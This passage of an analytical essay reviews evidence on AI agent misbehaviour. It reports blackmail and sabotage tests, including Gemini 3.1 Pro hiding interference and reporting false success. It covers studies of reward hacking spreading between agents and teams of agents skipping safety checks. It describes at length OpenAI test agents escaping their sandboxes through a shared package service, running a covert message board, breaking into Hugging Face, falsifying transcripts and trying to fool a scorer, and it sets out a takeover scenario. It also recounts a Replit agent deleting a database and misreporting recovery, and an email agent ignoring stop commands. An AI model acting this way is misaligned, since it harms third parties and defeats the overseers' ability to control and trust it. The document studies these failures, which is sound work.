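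These results support the alignment view more directly than the blackmail does, because behaviour improved after Anthropic changed the training, even in situations unlike the new training examples. A lawyer could still describe the original failure as a conventional case of inadequate testing as well as misalignment, since the company prepared a product for conversation and then released it to work with tools.

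A perfect score on the blackmail test is weak evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, according to the company's report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which repeated two of the published scenarios, likewise concludes that a real test needs scenarios that are harder and less public.

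In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and the project leader overrules the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it replaced a file the experiment needed with zeros, then reported a routine success.

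Among the eleven other models, only one run in 220 involved hidden interference. Many of these models blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. A security engineer would want to prevent both kinds of interference, though the hidden kind is more dangerous because nobody knows there is anything to repair.

### Anecdotes, controls and loaded words

Researchers at AISI had already warned against reading too much into such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. People were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly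 been prompting Nim.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the web browsing.

They also want better control conditions. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and are alarmed when it follows the more sinister one. A control could test the same conflict in a harmless setting, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the original experiment may have measured only how models handle conflicting instructions.

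The blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it showed models can behave this way, but think it gave little evidence of how often they would. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has one stable character. They point out that an actor who plays a gangster may be harmless off stage. This is a fair warning about explaining a model's behaviour, but an agent with a real password can do harm even while playing a role.

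Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that a single frightening example is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They reply that researchers still need to know whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and one call isn't enough to tell which. They call it suggestive that models sometimes write out their deceptive plans, but warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They concede that their comparison of AI to apes is imperfect, because AI is improving quickly and apes were not.

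Lynch and colleagues meet some of these demands by running each scenario repeatedly and looking for innocent explanations. But they searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and committed to the predictions and analysis before each one. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions banned workarounds and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

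Only 7 per cent of agents running gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Both models had the same opportunity to cheat, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them, as the alignment view would predict.

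Small changes to the agents' surroundings also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code which passed the visible tests, 44 per cent cheated, though they had not seen any other agent do so. Agents also often said they copied a teammate because the teammate's work had been accepted. A human contractor who saw a client accept forbidden shortcuts might likewise conclude that the client did not mind. An agent that drew this conclusion could still be aligned by Christiano's definition, even though it was mistaken about what its employer wanted.

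That explanation doesn't cover every case, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that the system had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the record, which included code that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

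Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. A company could apply this result by accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and by circulating warnings before then.

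The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. The models did not change during these experiments, so a company could remove most of this effect by starting a new conversation.

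Behavior learned in training is harder to remove because every new conversation starts with the same model. Vaid cites several earlier studies in which reward hacking learned in training spread to unrelated tasks. A company with that problem would have to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second programming problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

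### Why teams of agents check less

A team can also do worse than its members without cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. That would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal.

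A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

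In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. Each team member tended to stay within its own assignment. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had taken those three steps. The same explanation was weaker for the news task.

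Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably solve it. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, by making the agents more cautious without making them check more.

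A hospital or an airline might choose the same remedy for a human team, and here it needed no retraining. But the remedy still depends on alignment, because the model has to use its authority well. A safety lead that behaved like Gemini in the sabotage scenario could do more damage than an ordinary programmer. Srinivasan and colleagues also took the single agent's behaviour as their standard for an aligned team. They tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to judge the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

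### From staged tests to deployed agents

How often a deployed agent causes a particular harm depends on how often the relevant situation arises and how often the agent misbehaves in it. Staged experiments estimate only how often the agent misbehaves. If disputes like the one in the sabotage scenario arose in one job in 100,000, and an agent hid its interference in 55 per cent of them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, there would be about 5.5 cases of hidden interference per million jobs. If they arose in one job in 1,000, there would be 550. Only records of real use can show which figure is closer.

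Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case outside a test, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. One case shows that such behaviour is possible in real use, but not that it is common.

Differences between an experiment's conditions probably apply more widely than the measured rates of misbehavior. Vaid changed one sentence and kept the model the same, and Anthropic changed the training and kept the test the same, so both identified causes that could also operate in real work. Those causes may be stronger or weaker there, because a real programming team might have few faulty tests or a manager who notices the first cheat.

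Test awareness is harder to allow for. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, or play along with a scenario it takes to be fiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced such suspicions in 12 of its 20 runs, and hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion affected its behavior, and the model may have had suspicions it did not voice.

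Small samples also limit what a good result can establish. Ten of the models Lynch and colleagues tested never hid any interference in 20 runs each. But a model that hid interference 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of hiding none in 20 independent runs.

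## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Researchers had built the blackmail and sabotage scenarios to see whether models would misbehave, but here the agents attacked a real company during a test meant only to measure how well they could hack.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical account of the failure and its causes. Two researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research wrote the other report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together and what reasons they gave.

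OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because leaving them on would have spoiled the measurement.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection for fetching them.

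### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

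On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and caused an outage. Over the next two days OpenAI's security team found an unauthorised account, blocked the flaw behind the administrator access, withdrew the sandboxes' shared password and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

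Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Late that evening, an agent with an apparently impossible task worked out that it could leave messages in the names of folders it created in Artifactory, and it soon asked for help that way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this new message board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

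The attack began with passwords and access keys that other people had left exposed online. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and then found a way to run their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had also copied four private code repositories.

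Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data.

On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in.

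### What the agents were after

Early accounts described the agents as stealing answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and that a Hugging Face employee thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task.

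The agents held those flags back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect an automated scorer that would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Most of the later work on the board went into ways to fool this scorer, and agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

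Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

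The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for risky experiments, choosing ones that had nearly used up their computing budgets. In one type, an agent tried to crash the software it was supposed to hack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its own task, but the others would learn something.

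### Causes in engineering and management

OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of the protections in its public products. A hacking test requires turning off filters that block hacking, but OpenAI might have been able to keep other protections on. In preliminary tests after the break-in, OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with a public product's instructions and surrounding software.

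That result does not mean that only seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. A few agents made the main discoveries and the rest copied them, so seven might still have done much of the damage. But so few agents might never have found one another.

The shared package service was a more basic weakness. Wijk and colleagues report that after the rebuild, agents could still create message folders with only the permissions they needed to install packages. A separate copy of the service for each run would have blocked those messages. Removing the service's internet connection would have closed the agents' main way out, even if its code had unknown flaws. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

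OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it knew about the incident.

The management failure is harder to excuse. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why messages between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert had seen agents passing messages through Artifactory. So people at OpenAI had the important facts before the evaluations restarted, but the leaders who needed them did not. Investigators using Leveson's method look for this kind of missing report.

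OpenAI had other chances to intervene. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, advises reassessing an agent's tools and permissions each time it gains a new capability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). By that standard, OpenAI should have reconsidered the evaluation as soon as agents gained administrator access in June.

### Causes in training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the break-in. The first is reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not inspect. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

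Some of this probing began because a task was broken. In another example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Training like this teaches a model to look for workarounds when the permitted method fails.

The second pattern is that agents persist at tasks that seem impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

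OpenAI calls the third pattern unauthorised communication. It trains its agents to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool used other channels during training, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The most serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became more common as one training run went on.

Fourth, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the sender had no authority to give it.

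These training causes are partly engineering failures too. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, and thinks this probably made the model more likely to use Artifactory as a message board later. If so, the weak security that let agents out in May also helped teach the model behaviour that it repeated in July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service.

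### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Remedy that would have acted on it | What the remedy could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced safeguards | Instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model to review risky actions | Agents that ignore the instructions or mislead the reviewer |
| A shared service with a route to the internet | A separate service for each run, with no outside connection | Routes through other services |
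| Weak monitoring | Automated checks of reasoning and actions, with the power to stop a run | Agents whose reasoning does not reveal their plans |
| A warning that did not reach the right people | Rules for passing on warnings, and a named person who can stop a run | Behaviour that staff do not recognise as dangerous |
| Rewarded cheating | Training that grades how an agent completed a task | Cheating that the grader cannot detect |
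| Persistence on impossible tasks | Fewer broken tasks, and rewards for stopping and reporting a problem | Agents that give up on tasks they could solve |
| Unauthorised communication | Training against the use of unofficial channels | Channels unlike those in training |
| Goals adopted from other agents | Training to distrust instructions from unverified sources | Persuasive messages unlike those in training |

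The first four remedies are conventional tools, and the last four are forms of alignment training. OpenAI has adopted or is developing versions of nearly all of them. The evidence for the conventional remedies is better so far, because OpenAI has tested some of its safeguards on records of the incident or on repeats of the evaluation, while it mostly describes the training remedies as still under way.

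Events after the July outage give some support to the alignment view. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, but agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the restart. A security engineer could reply that OpenAI had repaired particular flaws but left the agents sharing a service that had an outside connection. The episode is therefore good evidence against fixing flaws one at a time, but weak evidence against proper isolation.

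Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### Whether the agents recognised a boundary

The records of the break-in include much of the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often acknowledged this in writing, and the investigators saw none conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents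 were taking part.

A few agents refused to join the break-in. One that did join kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk. Another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

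None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One had noticed exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

If the written reasoning is accurate, many of these agents were misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, because they knowingly acted against what the developer intended. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects that inference. She said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the investigators had the agents' messages and reasoning but no system logs, and that such text does not reliably show what happened.

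Her objection has some merit. The transcripts recorded actions as well as reasoning, but the agents had developed a way to falsify them, so an agent could appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different logs.

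OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations, and Hugging Face's records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so the evidence for the break-in does not depend on what the agents wrote about their reasons. The agents' motives are less certain. Summerfield and colleagues had already warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

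Some of the agents' actions suggest that they recognised a boundary, such as when one described a malicious file as a "standalone metadata test". But hackers often disguise files this way, and a model could have learned the habit from their writing. Khlaaf makes a similar point about the message board, whose language reminds her of hacking forums from the early 2000s. She would want investigators to examine the training data and rewards before saying anything about intent.

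### The case for negligence

Security specialists were among the first to blame OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", as Klonick reports. Jake Williams of IANS Research said that when a company claims its model escaped a sandbox, it may be admitting that it built the sandbox badly. Klonick herself concluded on 29 July, four weeks before the two reports came out, that the episode was ordinary corner-cutting.

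The reports support much of that verdict. OpenAI had already built monitors that it did not use here, and on 27 June its staff let a suspicious run continue. Using the monitors and stopping the run would probably have cost little compared with the harm, which is the comparison Hand's formula calls for. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Klonick's remark that someone "left the door open" fits the later evidence less well. The agents used several previously unknown flaws and found a new way out after OpenAI had blocked an old one, so a company that fixed only its known flaws would not have been safe. OpenAI could still have been negligent, because it knew it was testing models that might find such flaws.

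Khlaaf's argument from negligence does not depend on what the agents intended. She points out that a badly built nuclear reactor can run out of control, and nobody concludes that the reactor is intelligent. She also thinks that a security researcher who built a self-spreading program and let it escape from a poor sandbox would be in serious trouble, and that OpenAI should not be treated more leniently.

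She went too far in saying that OpenAI gave the agents ambiguous goals and did not monitor them. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended weakness, and OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The alerts make OpenAI look worse than her claim did.

Khlaaf also says the models were only pursuing an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. People who hold the alignment view could accept nearly all of this, and would add that OpenAI did not mean to train its models to break into other companies. On this point she disagrees with them mainly about whether to describe the agents as having intentions.

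### Whether the "rogue AI" story serves companies

Klonick and Khlaaf both argue that OpenAI benefits when people describe the break-in as the work of rogue machines. The story makes the company's models sound powerful and draws attention away from the people who ran the test.

Klonick's evidence for the first benefit comes from OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. She reads the apology as an advertisement for a system so advanced that it had hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that offers its models for cyber defence, which she sees as a way to turn the victim into a customer. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps advertise an industry's products by accepting its grandest claims. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the break-in.

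In the August report, OpenAI similarly described how dangerous groups of agents had become, then urged organisations to use more AI in their defences. Khlaaf sees this as selling a solution to a problem the company created. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity, but that the wider implications are real.

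Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, rejected the marketing explanation in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer. He conceded that OpenAI might gain something from presenting a security failure as proof of capability. But he doubted that this could outweigh the damage from showing customers a model that OpenAI could not control and that might attack other companies.

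Some evidence of the agents' abilities also came from Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. On 16 July, before it knew whose system was responsible, Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous AI system. But Hugging Face is an AI company too, and its chief executive later called the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing". A company can exaggerate a real danger for commercial reasons, so the quality of the evidence matters more than who benefits from it.

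The claim that the story excuses OpenAI has mixed support. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which makes it sound like bad luck. But in its summary from the same day, OpenAI says the incident "should never have occurred" and admits weaknesses in how staff handled the early warnings.

Klonick's larger concern is that a mistaken account of the incident will lead to the wrong law. Members of Congress responded to the announcement with a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, but she would put reporting, audits and liability first. The events of 27 June partly support her, because a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone recognises the danger and has a reason to act.

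### The case for treating it as a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She was comparing it with the reward hacking of six months earlier, and was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to falsify records.

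Cotra imagines a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden group on the company's computers, which she thinks leading models will probably be able to do by the end of February 2027. They would then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As staff handed over more of their work, the group could gain control of the company's operations and the development of its later models. She is not sure that another clear warning will come before it is too late.

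Two events after 13 July resemble early steps in this scenario. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The same day, agents running on a different model found security keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, on the public evidence, agents could have set up a lasting hidden presence at OpenAI, although he doubted that they had.

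However, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people, though the agents took great trouble to deceive an automated scorer. Many agents stopped when their runs ended, and nobody has reported that they tried to survive. OpenAI's staff began shutting down the evaluation within hours of understanding what was happening, and by 25 July they had stopped all use of the research model.

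Khlaaf thinks Cotra should have said that the evidence was inconclusive. The 50 per cent figure is certainly an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. Cotra makes a stronger, narrower point that the agents hid their work from the scorer because they expected it to judge them, and that agents expecting people to judge them might try just as hard to deceive those people.

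Newton argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do, even though they do not fully control them. OpenAI was at fault for missing the warnings, but it had also reinforced the behaviour unintentionally in training, which shows the limits of its control. Those limits do not excuse the failure, because a company that knows its control is weak has more reason to take precautions. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no laboratory had a robust solution and that his company should respond as if the incident had happened to it.

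### What the investigators could not check

The outside investigation was unusually open for the AI industry, but OpenAI set its limits. According to Wijk and colleagues, the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Nearly all the records they studied dated from 7 to 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own computers, the quality of its safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. The account of the training causes therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

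OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote the agents' original reasoning only thirty times. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions.

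Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They found errors in its work and thought it tended to accept the agents' own view of events. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators' findings changed as they got more time and data. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third they had about 1,300, including those of nearly all the agents active on the main board. They discovered only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. Khlaaf argues that a company should not choose its own investigators or decide what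 they see. The same objection applies to proposals for voluntary investigations after future incidents.

### What a single case can establish

The break-in showed that agents in separate sandboxes can find each other, share discoveries and attack an outside business without instructions from a person, so a company can no longer argue that they won't. It also showed that a leading developer can have useful safeguards and fail to apply them.

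We can learn much less from the break-in about how often such things happen. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. An agent's chance of misbehaving seems to have depended heavily on whether it had found the others, as in Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating.

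The research model's 95 per cent share of the agents involved does not prove that it was more prone to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had launched 19 times as many agents with the research model as with GPT-5.6 Sol, equal rates of misbehaviour would have produced the same share. A fair comparison needs the number of agents that ran on each model, the difficulty of their tasks and the time they had.

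Researchers also cannot tell from a single case which of the eight causes mattered most, because all were present at once. To find out, they would need to repeat the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment and change one thing at a time, such as the shared service, the impossible tasks or the model's training. OpenAI's preliminary test of its product instructions was an experiment of this kind. Outsiders cannot easily run the other experiments, because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model and even the invited investigators could not use it.

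## Records of other AI agent failures

The Hugging Face break-in had causes in security, management and training. Other recorded incidents can be compared with it, but most of the records contain much less detail about what the agent did and why.

### Three failures in everyday work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that Lemkin had written important instructions in capital letters. The agent removed 1,206 records about executives, invented four thousand user records, and falsely told Lemkin that the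 data could not be recovered. Replit had backups, and its introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, according to The Stack.

The agent could reach the live database while it was developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. A separate database for development would have prevented the loss, whatever led the agent to ignore its instructions, but it would not have stopped the agent from inventing records or giving false advice about recovery. The agent later wrote that it had violated Lemkin's "explicit trust and instructions", but a model can produce such an apology without a reliable record of why it acted.

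In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro fix a problem. The agent decided to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working in, causing an outage that lasted 13 hours, according to Huang. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two AWS regions in mainland China.

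Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the change. The article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also includes Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public reply, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.

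Amazon is probably right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But its explanation doesn't cover why the agent deleted the environment, or whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done so. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Checking that would require error rates for similar work done with and without the tools. Huang also mentions a possible management cause, Amazon's target for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work.

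In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting messages in bulk. She told it to stop three times from her phone, then ran to her computer to shut it down. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its conversation to fit the model's limits, which lost her instruction. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, and she called trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake", according to ForkLog.

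Permission to read messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox. A stop button that shut down the program directly would have limited the damage. The lost instruction looks like a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since the model no longer had it. The ignored stop messages are harder to classify. If the program held them back until the model finished its work, the model could not have obeyed them, but if the model received them while it was working, it disregarded its user three times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the evidence that could settle such questions: activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools.

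An ordinary control would have prevented most of the damage in all three cases. This supports the conventional-tools view less than it seems to, because the cases became public after damage had occurred, and damage usually requires a missing control. Few people would hear about an agent that tried to delete a live database but had no credential to do so. News reports therefore show that missing controls matter, but not how often agents try to do something harmful.

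Huang doubts that approving individual operations is enough, because a user might approve 47 reasonable-looking steps without seeing where they lead. This describes the email case better than the other two, in which a reviewer could have refused one obviously destructive step.

### What public databases record

Several organisations collect incidents like these, mostly from news reports. Sorting them by root cause would require a scheme that separates, for example, excessive permissions, lost instructions and goals learned in training. It would also require more information about each case than news reports usually contain.

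The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries and explanations. In its *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), the explanation describes the escapes as a malfunction or a failure of containment. People who see such escapes as a security problem and people who see them as an alignment problem could both accept that label, because it covers both a sandbox with a vulnerability and an agent that searched for the vulnerability.

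The summaries also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but the data were recoverable. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

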